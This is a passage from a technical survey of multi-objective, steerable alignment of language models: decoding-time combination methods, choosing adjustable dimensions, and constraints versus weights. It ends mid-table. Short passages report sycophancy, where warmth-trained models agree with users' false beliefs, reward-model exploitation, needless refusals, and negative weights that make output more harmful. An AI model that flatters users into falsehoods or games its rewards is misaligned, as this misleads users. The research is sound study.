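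Results from newer models don't clearly support either side. In the LambdaMix paper, the prompt version's harmlessness span grew from 0.15 with 4 billion parameters to 0.38 with 9 billion and 1.21 with 27 billion. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that prompts work better in larger models. But the prompt version's helpfulness span did not grow, and its control on the mathematics task was weak at every size.

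Prompt conditioning is also fragile within a single setup. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, which states the weights in much the same way, and its front stayed collapsed after four rounds of training. They think the starting model's responses varied too little. If two responses score almost the same on each objective, changing the weights rarely changes which one is preferred, so training does little to make the model respond to the weights.

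A fair test would train both versions on the same model, with the same number of adapter parameters and responses, and tune each learning rate separately. It would run each version with LambdaMix's schedule, with uniform draws and with the adversary, and measure span and reversals throughout training using scorers that neither version had trained on. If the prompt version caught up after more updates, the disagreement would be about training speed. Developers might then prefer prompts, since one model could serve users with different weights in the same batch. If the prompt version's span stayed narrow under every way of drawing weights, that would be good evidence for giving each objective its own parameters. The present results seem to fit a difference in speed somewhat better, because MAESTRO shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to follow weights stated in text.

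## Combining objectives during text generation

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A developer can shift the balance between objectives by adjusting these probabilities instead of the model's parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduce multi-objective decoding (MOD), which trains one specialist model per objective, as rewarded soups does, but combines the models' outputs.

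### Multiplying the specialists' probabilities

The rule follows from the formula for the best penalised policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β). Suppose specialist i is that policy, πᵢ, for reward rᵢ, and all specialists share a reference model and a β. Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its trade-off weight and multiply the results. The weights sum to one, so the powers of π_ref multiply back to π_ref, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

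Π πᵢ(y|x)^wᵢ = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x,y)/β) / (a number that depends only on the prompt)

Dividing this by its total over all responses gives the best policy for the weighted reward. For any weights, two specialists can therefore be combined to give the policy that would be the target of a separate training run, regardless of how the specialists' parameters are related.

The product can favor an answer that each specialist rarely gives. In the Conditional Language Policy example, the three possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). If β = 0.1 and the reference model assigns all three the same probability, each specialist gives the balanced answer a probability of 8%. Their product at equal weights gives it 86%, while averaging their probabilities would leave it at 8%.

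This works only because the penalty keeps some probability on answers that neither specialist favours. Without a penalty, each specialist always gives its own best answer, so the product of their probabilities is zero for all three answers. Shi and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably combine such specialists, because their outputs don't show which of the unused answers is a good compromise.

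### From whole responses to single tokens

There are too many possible responses to sum the product over all of them, so MOD applies the rule to each token separately. Suppose the helpfulness specialist assigns two candidate tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the brevity specialist assigns them (0.3, 0.7). At equal weights, the products are √(0.8 · 0.3) ≈ 0.49 and √(0.2 · 0.7) ≈ 0.37, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.57, 0.43). With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the result is about (0.72, 0.28).

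MOD then picks the most probable token instead of sampling one. In this step, it picks the first candidate whenever helpfulness has more than about 38% of the weight, so most changes to the weights would not change the token.

The token rule is only approximate because it ignores how well the specialists agree about the rest of the response. The exact probability of a token is proportional to

Π πᵢ(token)^wᵢ · (sum over all continuations of Π πᵢ(continuation)^wᵢ)

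The sum in brackets equals one if the specialists assign the same probabilities to every continuation, and shrinks as their probabilities diverge. For example, both specialists might open the answer about the wine stain with "Wine" 60% of the time and "Blot" 40% of the time. After "Wine", the helpfulness specialist writes a long guide 99% of the time and one line otherwise, while the brevity specialist does the reverse. After "Blot", both write the same five steps. The token rule at equal weights opens with "Wine" 60% of the time, but the exact share is 23%, because one of the specialists writes the long guide only 1% of the time after "Wine", and the other writes the one line just as rarely.

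Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a clear case of this with GPT-2. They multiplied its probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find physicists who also wrote books. The token rule gave too much probability to "a great guy", whose opening words suit both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the product over whole completions and at 0.090 with the token rule. Specialists fine-tuned from one reference model probably differ less than GPT-2's probabilities under these two prompts, so the error in MOD may be smaller.

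Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several responses in parallel. It keeps a running estimate of how much the token rule has overweighted or underweighted each response, and regularly copies the underweighted ones and drops the overweighted ones. The result approaches the exact product as the number of parallel responses grows, but every model has to run on each response. The method also works with bytes instead of tokens, so unlike MOD, it can combine models with different vocabularies.

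### Results for multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues trained specialist models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's. MOD also beat averaging on every pair of objectives, but did worse than separate reinforcement-learning runs on harmlessness and humour.

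They also combined three Tulu 2 models of different sizes. These have no common reference model, so the derivation doesn't cover them.

| Model or combination | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding specialist, 7 billion parameters | 33 | 41.7 |
| Safety specialist, 13 billion | 45.5 | 26.2 |
| General specialist, 13 billion | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 44 | 45.1 |

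The last combination is better at coding than the coding specialist. With equal weights, however, the combined model is worse at coding than any of the three models. A user could hardly have predicted either result from the weights, although Shi and colleagues describe this as precise control.

In practice, specialists are never exactly optimal. For whole responses, Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for a response and C limits the specialists' KL divergence from the reference model. At C = 5 the bound is about 300 times L, and small errors at each token add up in L, so the bound guarantees little for long answers.

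The weights in the formula can also be negative. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (2, −1), the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0. A specialist trained to be harmless can therefore be used to make the combined model more harmful, so a developer who offers such a control should restrict the range of weights.

### Reward models that score the next token

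MOD needs a full model trained for each objective, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Freezing the large model and using smaller reward models to adjust its next-token probabilities takes less. However, ordinary reward models are trained on finished responses and may score partial ones inaccurately. Some methods therefore extend the text for each candidate token before scoring it, but this is slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested one such method in *GenARM*, and it took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for their own method.

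GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities ρ. The reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

r(x,y) = Σ log ρ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Training uses ordinary comparisons and raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. With one reward model per objective, the probability of the next token is proportional to

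π_base(yₜ) · Π ρᵢ(yₜ)^(wᵢ/β)

Suppose the two reward models give two candidate next tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and the frozen model gives them (0.6, 0.4). With equal weights and β = 1, the combined probabilities are about (0.66, 0.34). The proof applies to whole responses, so this rule has the same token-level error as MOD.

With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups and did about as well as separate reinforcement-learning runs. Xu and colleagues let the exponent for harmlessness rise to 5 but capped the one for helpfulness at 1, so the exponents were not ordinary trade-off weights.

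### PARM

GenARM runs one reward model per objective, and each learns without regard to the others. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single reward model that takes the weights as input. Its adapted matrices have the form

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · M(w) · A

where s is a constant and B and A are thin matrices, as in an ordinary low-rank adapter. An ordinary adapter pairs each column of B with one row of A. The small square matrix M(w) makes the adapter bilinear, because it can pair any column with any row and set the strength of each pair.

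In the experiments, M(w) consists of two four-by-four blocks. One is learned during training and is the same for all users, so it can capture what the objectives have in common. A linear layer computes the other from the trade-off weights, so a user's choice sets only 16 numbers per adapted matrix. During training, the trade-off weights are sampled at random, as in COS-DPO.

Lin and colleagues report hypervolume and the average weighted total, which is the sum of the scores multiplied by the requested weights, averaged over all settings:

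| Model that writes the text | Objectives | Measure | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 2 | Hypervolume | 89.96 | 99.34 | 113.38 |
| | | Weighted total | 2.15 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca, 65 billion, with 7-billion guides | 2 | Hypervolume | 96.57 | 114.76 | 121.73 |
| | | Weighted total | 2.94 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, with 1.1-billion guides | 3 | Hypervolume | 42.92 | 44.38 | 82.12 |
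| | | Weighted total | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

In the last two cases, MOD is a variant that uses small specialists to guide the frozen model. PARM's main practical advantage is that it can guide a model nine times its size, so nobody has to train the 65-billion-parameter model. In the smallest test, rewarded soups reached a hypervolume of only 69.79 with specialists trained the same way as MOD's, which supports combining outputs rather than averaging parameters.

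Lin and colleagues treat the weighted total as a measure of how well a model follows the weights, but it is also high when all scores are high. The narrow policy in the earlier example, which barely responds to its user, would get 8.1, and the wide policy only 7.2. Their plots are better evidence of control, showing that GenARM's results cluster and leave gaps while PARM's are spread along the whole front.

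The gain over GenARM seems to come mostly from the adapter. When Lin and colleagues trained a single reward model with Panacea's simpler adapter, hypervolume was 101.81, barely higher than GenARM's. They also appear to have used the plain trade-off weights for GenARM, without the extra range for harmlessness that Xu and colleagues allowed, which may have lowered GenARM's score. *UniARM* (2026), another attempt at a single reward model for all objectives, still builds on both methods.

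### Choosing the worst-case weights while writing

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, consider a developer who doesn't know the right weights and wants no objective to fall too low. Their method, RMOD, picks new weights every few words:

1. The model drafts 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. For every objective, a value function (a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response) scores each draft.
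3. The program searches for the weights that minimise log(average of exp(λ Σ wᵢVᵢ)), where Vᵢ is a draft's value on objective i and the average runs over the drafts.
4. It appends the draft with the highest weighted total under those weights, and starts again.

The search shifts weight towards whichever objective is doing worst. Its results therefore depend on where each reward's zero point is set, which doesn't matter in an ordinary weighted sum. If harmlessness scores run from −10 to 0 and helpfulness scores from 0 to 10, harmlessness will always appear to be doing worse.

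In theory, RMOD chooses randomly among drafts under the worst-case weights, which protects every objective on average. Picking a single draft can remove that protection. With the values from the earlier example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the worst-case weights are equal, so the balanced draft again scores lower than the other two. The next round can correct the imbalance only if enough of the response remains.

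Son and colleagues tested RMOD on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with GPT-4o scoring each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the lower of the two scores with the lower score of the original model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of these comparisons, and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. With about 1,000 prompts, that difference could be due to chance. RMOD's advantage over equal weights was larger when the reward models did the scoring, and it held with up to ten objectives, although both versions got worse as the number of objectives grew.

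Always choosing the highest total also makes the method vulnerable to scoring errors. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) combines objectives over reasoning steps instead of single tokens. It proves that corrupted rewards can have an unbounded effect on such a choice, but only a bounded effect on one based on pairwise comparisons. Text from its own version was judged 47% less toxic than text from a version that picks deterministically.

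### Contrasting prompts

In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) use prompts instead of specialist models. They write two prompts for each objective, one that encourages the desired quality and one that discourages it. For each candidate token, they divide its probability under the encouraging prompt by its probability under the discouraging one. The token's final probability is proportional to the weighted sum of these ratios across objectives. A very unlikely token can have a huge ratio by accident, so they first exclude tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

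Compared with multiplying ratios, adding them favours tokens that have a high ratio for one objective and a low ratio for another. For example, one token might have ratios of 9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, while another has a ratio of 2 for both. At equal weights, the first token gets 69% of their combined probability if the ratios are added and 32% if they are multiplied.

Before generation, the method uses one reward model per objective to find high- and low-scoring responses, from which GPT-4 writes the prompts. It needs no reward model during generation. On HH-RLHF, the contrast raised the helpfulness score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 1.43 to 1.76. The gain was smaller for a Llama 2 model that Fu and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning (2.68 to 2.86), and on a second dataset that model's helpfulness fell from 2.18 to 2.05.

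### MATO

MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, computes rewards from the language model's own next-token probabilities, so it needs no reward models. For each preference, such as "use concise language", the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability with that description in the prompt and its probability without it. To combine preferences, MATO raises the probabilities under each description to the power of that preference's weight, then multiplies them together with the probabilities under one prompt that lists all the preferences and weights. It then makes 80 small updates per token to move the result further from what the model would write without preferences in the prompt.

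The weights also change during the response. If Rₖ is the total reward for preference k so far,

new weight of k ∝ wₖ · exp(−Rₖ/τ)

If a user wants an 80/20 balance and τ = 1, as in the experiments, the weights become equal when the favoured preference leads by 1.4 points and reverse to 20/80 when it leads by 2.8. Rₖ adds up over all tokens, so a lead of 2.8 after 300 tokens requires an average lead of less than 0.01 per token. The correction could therefore cancel much of the user's requested weighting in a long answer.

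Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions with four preferences each. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, GPT-4o gave MATO an average score of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for a prompt that lists the preferences. The average score on the worst-served preference rose more, from 3.23 to 3.42. On the smallest Qwen3, multiplying the probabilities with fixed weights and no extra updates scored 2.73, no better than the prompt's 2.78, so the gain depends on the weight changes and extra updates.

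### Prompted and trained methods compared

When Luo and colleagues compared methods on helpfulness and humour, MOD, separate reinforcement-learning runs and Rewards-in-Context all produced smoother trade-off fronts than plain prompts but generally scored lower. MATO scored well and had a much better spread than plain prompts, so its changing weights can't have entirely cancelled the user's request.

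The poor spread of prompting fits Karouzos and Aletras's finding that putting weights in the prompt gives weak control. The low scores of the trained methods are harder to explain. Besides the mismatch between training and test data, Luo and colleagues point to these methods' tendency to exploit flaws in the reward models. But exploiting those flaws should raise a method's scores here, because the same reward models were used for training and scoring. If reinforcement learning scores below a plain prompt on the reward it was trained to maximize, the training probably went badly or started from a model already weakened by imitating HH-RLHF. In the LambdaMix experiments, reinforcement learning raised hypervolume well above that of the untrained Qwen3.5. Luo and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a prompt is a strong baseline on a recent model, but weaker evidence that training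 lowers quality.

### Running cost, access and new objectives

All of these methods save training by doing more work for every response. With k objectives, they compare as follows:

| Method | Computation | Needed from the main model | To add an objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOD | k specialists per token | All next-token probabilities | Train a specialist |
| GenARM | Frozen model and k reward models per token | All next-token probabilities | Train a reward model |
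| PARM | Frozen model and one reward model per token | All next-token probabilities | Retrain the reward model |
| RMOD | 16 drafts per block, scored by k value functions | Drafts and their probabilities | Train a value function |
| Contrastive prompts | 2k prompts per token | All next-token probabilities | Write two prompts, using a reward model |
| MATO | k + 2 prompts per token | All next-token probabilities | Describe it in words |
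| Plain prompt | One prompt per token | Only the text | Describe it in words |

With three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, ten times as long as ordinary generation. Son and colleagues eliminated this slowdown by fine-tuning the model on RMOD's responses. The resulting model ran at normal speed and won 57.9% of the worst-case comparisons, but its balance between objectives could not be adjusted at inference.

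Luo and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per token for MATO and 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context, which also needed 3.4 hours of training. If both ran on the same hardware, MATO's extra time would exceed those 3.4 hours after about 370 responses of 300 tokens each. It would exceed the 144 hours of separate reinforcement-learning runs after about 16,000 responses. MATO therefore suits preferences that few people share or that change often, while a popular service with a fixed list of objectives would soon save more time by training a model than the training took.

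Access is a stricter limit for outside developers. Most of these methods need the full probability distribution over next tokens at every step, but commercial services often return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Unless the provider builds in a control, users of such a service can usually only describe the balance they want in the prompt.

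## Choosing the dimensions a user can adjust

MATO and contrastive prompts accept any preference that somebody can describe in words, but a developer who trains a steerable policy has to choose the objectives first. A quality makes a good adjustable dimension if it meets four conditions:

1. People agree on what it means.
2. A person, a formula or a model can score it.
3. It can change without dragging other qualities along.
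4. Users want different amounts of it.

People can agree on what a dimension means and still want different amounts of it. For example, two readers may both find an answer very long, but only one may want it shorter. If readers can't agree on whether an answer is long, a user who asks for a shorter one can't predict the result.

### Where the usual dimensions came from

Researchers built most of the relevant datasets to make answers better on average, and their dimensions reflect that aim. HH-RLHF made helpfulness and harmlessness the standard pair, and Open Assistant added ratings of qualities such as creativity and humour.

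Nvidia's researchers found that models trained on Open Assistant with SteerLM sometimes gave wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy answers. So for *HelpSteer*, they had about 200 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means being consistent and clear. Complexity is the expertise someone would need to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail. They left out humour and creativity because these help in story writing but not in tasks such as text classification, and can be a drawback in formal business settings. Because the value of humour depends on the task, it makes sense to leave it out of a general measure of quality but let users adjust it.

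In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of people as the annotator. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (knowing what one doesn't know and expressing uncertainty about it) and helpfulness. They split quality into these four aspects to make the scoring less ambiguous, then trained a reward model on the average of the four scores. On one of four test sets, this model predicted people's choices better than a version trained on a single overall score (65.2% against 62.0%), and on the others the two were about equal. The gain may have another cause, because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when scoring the aspects but only one at a time when giving the overall score.

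In both projects, the people who wrote the rating guidelines decided which qualities counted. Users had no part in the choice.

### Agreement between annotators

*HelpSteer2* kept the same five attributes and had at least three people rate each response. It measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa weights a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The table also gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets.

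| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness, *HelpSteer* | Correlation with helpfulness, *HelpSteer2* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Clearer guidelines explain some of the improvement, and selection explains the rest. The researchers kept the three annotators who agreed most out of up to five, removed people who often disagreed with others, and dropped prompts on which helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This excluded about half of all annotations, so the first column is a better guide to how much ordinary people agree. Some disagreement comes from individual preference rather than mistakes, as *HelpSteer2* acknowledges,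 and is worth keeping for a steerable model.

People agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, even though length is easy to see, possibly because verbosity ratings varied less (a standard deviation of 0.76, against 1.27 for helpfulness). When most responses get similar ratings, small differences of opinion lower kappa more. This problem is worse for coherence, because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4. A developer can avoid it for verbosity by counting words.

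### Which qualities can move separately

*HelpSteer* reports that its four specific attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three add almost nothing, and people who rate helpfulness in these datasets are mostly rating correctness.

The correlations also depend on which models wrote the responses. *HelpSteer2* used stronger models, which were nearly always coherent. Coherence no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones, so its correlation with helpfulness fell. Developers would have to measure the correlations again for each new generation of models.

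In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether such measurements predict the effects of training. For each pair of objectives, they calculated how often the preferred response in the data differed between the two (the conflict rate). They also had the starting model answer 400 prompts and measured how strongly its scores on the two objectives correlated. They then used MODPO to train 7-billion-parameter models at several weightings of helpfulness against another objective.

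| Second objective | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Brevity | 77% | 0.16 | None |

Training mostly for correctness, with only 10% of the weight on helpfulness, still raised the average helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that offering users a trade-off between the two would be "a false choice", because one model can serve both. Brevity and helpfulness did trade off, with shorter answers at low helpfulness weights and more helpful ones at high weights.

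The same measurements failed to predict the results on UltraFeedback. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following had correlations with helpfulness of 0.81 to 0.88 and conflict rates below 20%, yet every trained model scored worse on the second objective than the starting model did. The trained models had begun to write very long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict was at least partly a result of how the models generated text. Because the same reward model scored both versions, it is unclear whether the answers improved or the reward model just penalizes repetition. Each result also comes from a single training run.

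### Five common dimensions

The table applies the four conditions to five qualities that steerable models often use.

| Quality | Agreed meaning | Scoring | Moves separately | Different wishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Fairly good for ratings, but it combines several qualities | Needs a judge who understands the request | No, it nearly coincides with correctness | Few people want less |
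| Harmlessness | Unclear in borderline cases | Learned scorers, which may reward needless refusals | Often conflicts with helpfulness | Yes, in borderline cases |
| Humour | Clearer for attempts at humour than for success | Learned scorers | Correlation with quality of −0.10 in Open Assistant | Yes |
| Verbosity | Moderate, or exact if it means word count | Easy | Partly | Yes |
| Correctness | Fairly good | Possible where an answer can be checked | No, it nearly coincides with helpfulness | Practically nobody wants less |

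Verbosity is the best dimension to let users adjust. Wang and colleagues chose it as their second objective because preference training tends to make answers long, while many users want them both helpful and short. Humour is also a reasonable choice, though a control can increase the number of jokes more easily than their quality.

Helpfulness is a poor dimension for users to adjust, although it appears in nearly every experiment. A user who lowers its weight usually wants more of something else, such as brevity or caution, and accepts a less helpful answer in exchange. This is acceptable when the interface shows both qualities. Side effects on a quality that the interface doesn't show are worse, because users can't take them into account.

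### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth has several qualities that suit an adjustable dimension. People recognise it, a formula can score it, and some users want a friendly assistant while others prefer a dry one. To find out whether making a model warmer changes anything else, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, first released in 2025), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be warmer and measured their factual errors. They used GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, a Mistral model and a Qwen 2.5 model.

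The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses, then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the test, the question also included a sentence that expressed a feeling or a false belief.

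| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so an average increase of 7.4 points is large. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for unchanged questions and probably describes particular models under harder conditions. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

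Several checks suggest that warmth is the cause. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same responses, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking for warmth in the prompt also produced errors, though fewer and less consistently, so mistakes in the rewritten training data probably don't explain the whole result.

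Standard ability tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions, except for the smallest Llama, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge questions. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Reporting only the average side effect would also understate the harm, because warmth did the most damage when users were sad, which is probably when many of them would ask for more warmth.

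All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. No one has yet shown that either method preserves both qualities. Either way, a developer who offers a warmth control has to measure accuracy at every setting, using the kinds of messages people actually send.

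### Extracting dimensions from preference data

A list drawn up by designers can also miss what people care about. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of personalised answers, used a reward model to score responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The scores had little correlation with annotators' choices of the better personalised answer.

Developers can instead look for dimensions in the comparisons themselves, for example with principal component analysis. For each comparison, a program subtracts a reward model's internal vector for the rejected response from its vector for the preferred one. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction gives every response a score, so it can serve as an objective.

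The HelpSteer2 correlations give a small example of this. When helpfulness and correctness are standardised, the first component is their sum and explains 97% of the variation, while the second is their difference and explains 3%. The second component can still matter a lot, because a response that seems helpful but is wrong differs from a good one mainly in that component.

Helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.06, but the two components are again their sum and difference, which now account for 53% and 47% of the variation. The method has replaced two almost independent qualities that have clear names with "helpful and long" and "helpful and short". If the correlation were −0.06, the difference would come first. Components like these describe the data efficiently, but they would make poor settings for users.

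Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal numbers from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active for any text. A person or a language model reads the texts that most activate a feature and proposes a name, such as "apologises before answering". A judge then checks the name by predicting, from the name alone, which new texts will activate the feature. Principal components can be checked in the same way, and designed dimensions can be checked by measuring agreement between annotators.

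Even a feature with an accurate name may be a poor control. Extraction finds features that distinguish responses or influence annotators' choices, which can include flattery or heavy formatting. The results also depend on the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons. Responses can differ greatly on a feature without people disagreeing about it, whereas methods that split users' preferences into a few shared rewards look for differences between people. A developer still has to decide which features to offer.

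### What reward models represent

A steerable model can control a quality only as well as its reward model can recognise it. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench to test how well reward models recognise harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from the list of numbers the model uses to compute its reward. If the classifier does well on new responses, the reward model represents the quality in some form.

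No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. In the version with two labels per dimension, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% on harmlessness but 69.9% on coherence. A smaller model, RM-Gemma-2B, scored 72.5% on coherence but only 54.5% on harmlessness, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a harder version with three labels, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 67.0% in the results table, though the text gives 64.5%.

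Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the classifier always chose that label. Huo and colleagues balanced the labels to some degree, but identical scores from such different models suggest that some classifiers learned little about complexity.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the reward depends on the quality, because a network can represent something without using it. Huo and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. Higher probe accuracy correlated with better language model results on every dimension, with coefficients above 0.8. However, the reward models differed in size and amount of training data, and more data could have improved both probe accuracy and the results independently.

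The researchers measured how close each response was to typical examples of the six qualities. Some responses were far from all six, so their rewards probably depended on something outside the list. Discarding these responses during reinforcement learning raised the trained model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. Leaving out rewards that the six qualities don't explain may therefore be better than trusting them.

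### Objectives and constraints

Some qualities may be unsuitable for users to adjust, even if a model can control them well. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes objectives that users may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. It proposes learning reusable representations of both during training and letting people adjust the objectives at inference.

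Safe RLHF, published by Dai and colleagues in 2024, is a well-known way of training with a constraint. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, and solves

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the developer sets. As in MOPO, training adjusts a multiplier, here λ on the cost, until the policy meets the limit, so at any one moment the constraint is equivalent to some set of trade-off weights.

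Suppose a model can answer in a bold style, with a helpfulness of 9 and a cost of 3, or in a careful style, with a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 0. If the average cost can be at most 1, the best policy uses the bold style a third of the time and has an average helpfulness of 7. The multiplier λ settles at 1, which corresponds to equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

A weight fixes the rate at which one quality is traded for another, whereas a constraint fixes the level of one of them. Suppose better training raises the bold style's helpfulness to 10. A policy with equal weights then becomes bold all the time, and its average cost rises to 3. Under the constraint, the average cost stays at 1 and λ rises to 4/3. Users also can't exceed the limit by adjusting other qualities. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that, with an ordinary weight, someone could push the setting towards helpfulness to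 get less safe answers. As with MOPO, though, a limit on the average still permits individual harmful answers.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that the developer still makes the trade-off, but for everyone. A refusal level suitable for a children's homework service would be a nuisance to a toxicologist, who needs a level that could endanger the children. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) criticises training a single set of principles into a one-size-fits-all model, which needs retraining whenever the principles change. It proposes adapting the model to different safety requirements at inference.

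These designs give the decision to different people:

| Design | Who sets the level of caution |
| --- | --- |
| Harmlessness as an ordinary trade-off weight | The user |
| Safe RLHF | The developer, before training |
| Safety requirements supplied at inference | Whoever has permission to write them, such as the company running the service |
| A fixed minimum with adjustment above it | The developer sets the minimum and the user the rest |

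The last design seems the most sensible for harmlessness, because a constraint is much easier to justify for help with serious crimes than for a warning about hunting licences. Someone still has to decide which cases the constraint covers, and Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to offer. Correctness should also be a constraint, because the warmth experiments show that other controls can reduce it. It needs no control of its own, since hardly anyone wants less of it.

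## Stating preferences in words or in numbers

Once a developer has chosen the dimensions, users need a way to specify how much of each they want. They can supply a vector of numbers that changes a steerable model's parameters or decoding, as in LambdaMix and PARM. They can also write the numbers in the prompt, as in MAESTRO's "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", or describe what they want in words, such as "be frank, but not cruel".

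A number in a prompt is less precise than a vector of preference weights because the network processes it as text. The effect of "80% harmless" depends entirely on what the model learned in training, whereas a vector enters a formula, so weights of 0.70 and 0.71 produce slightly different models by construction.

| | Vector | Number in the prompt | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Any value, though equal steps may have unequal effects | Depends on training | Coarse |
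| Range of wishes | Only the trained dimensions | Mostly the trained dimensions | Anything a user can describe |
| Repeatability | The same weights give the same policy | New wording around the number may change the result | Two people may word the same wish differently |
| Ease for the user | Needs a control and a sense of its scale | Needs a sense of the scale | Easy to write, hard to fine-tune |

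### A wish that three weights cannot express

Suppose a student asks for feedback on an essay and adds, "Be blunt about my argument, but gentle about my spelling." The model has weights for frankness, kindness and brevity, and could write any of these responses:

| Response | Frankness | Kindness | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
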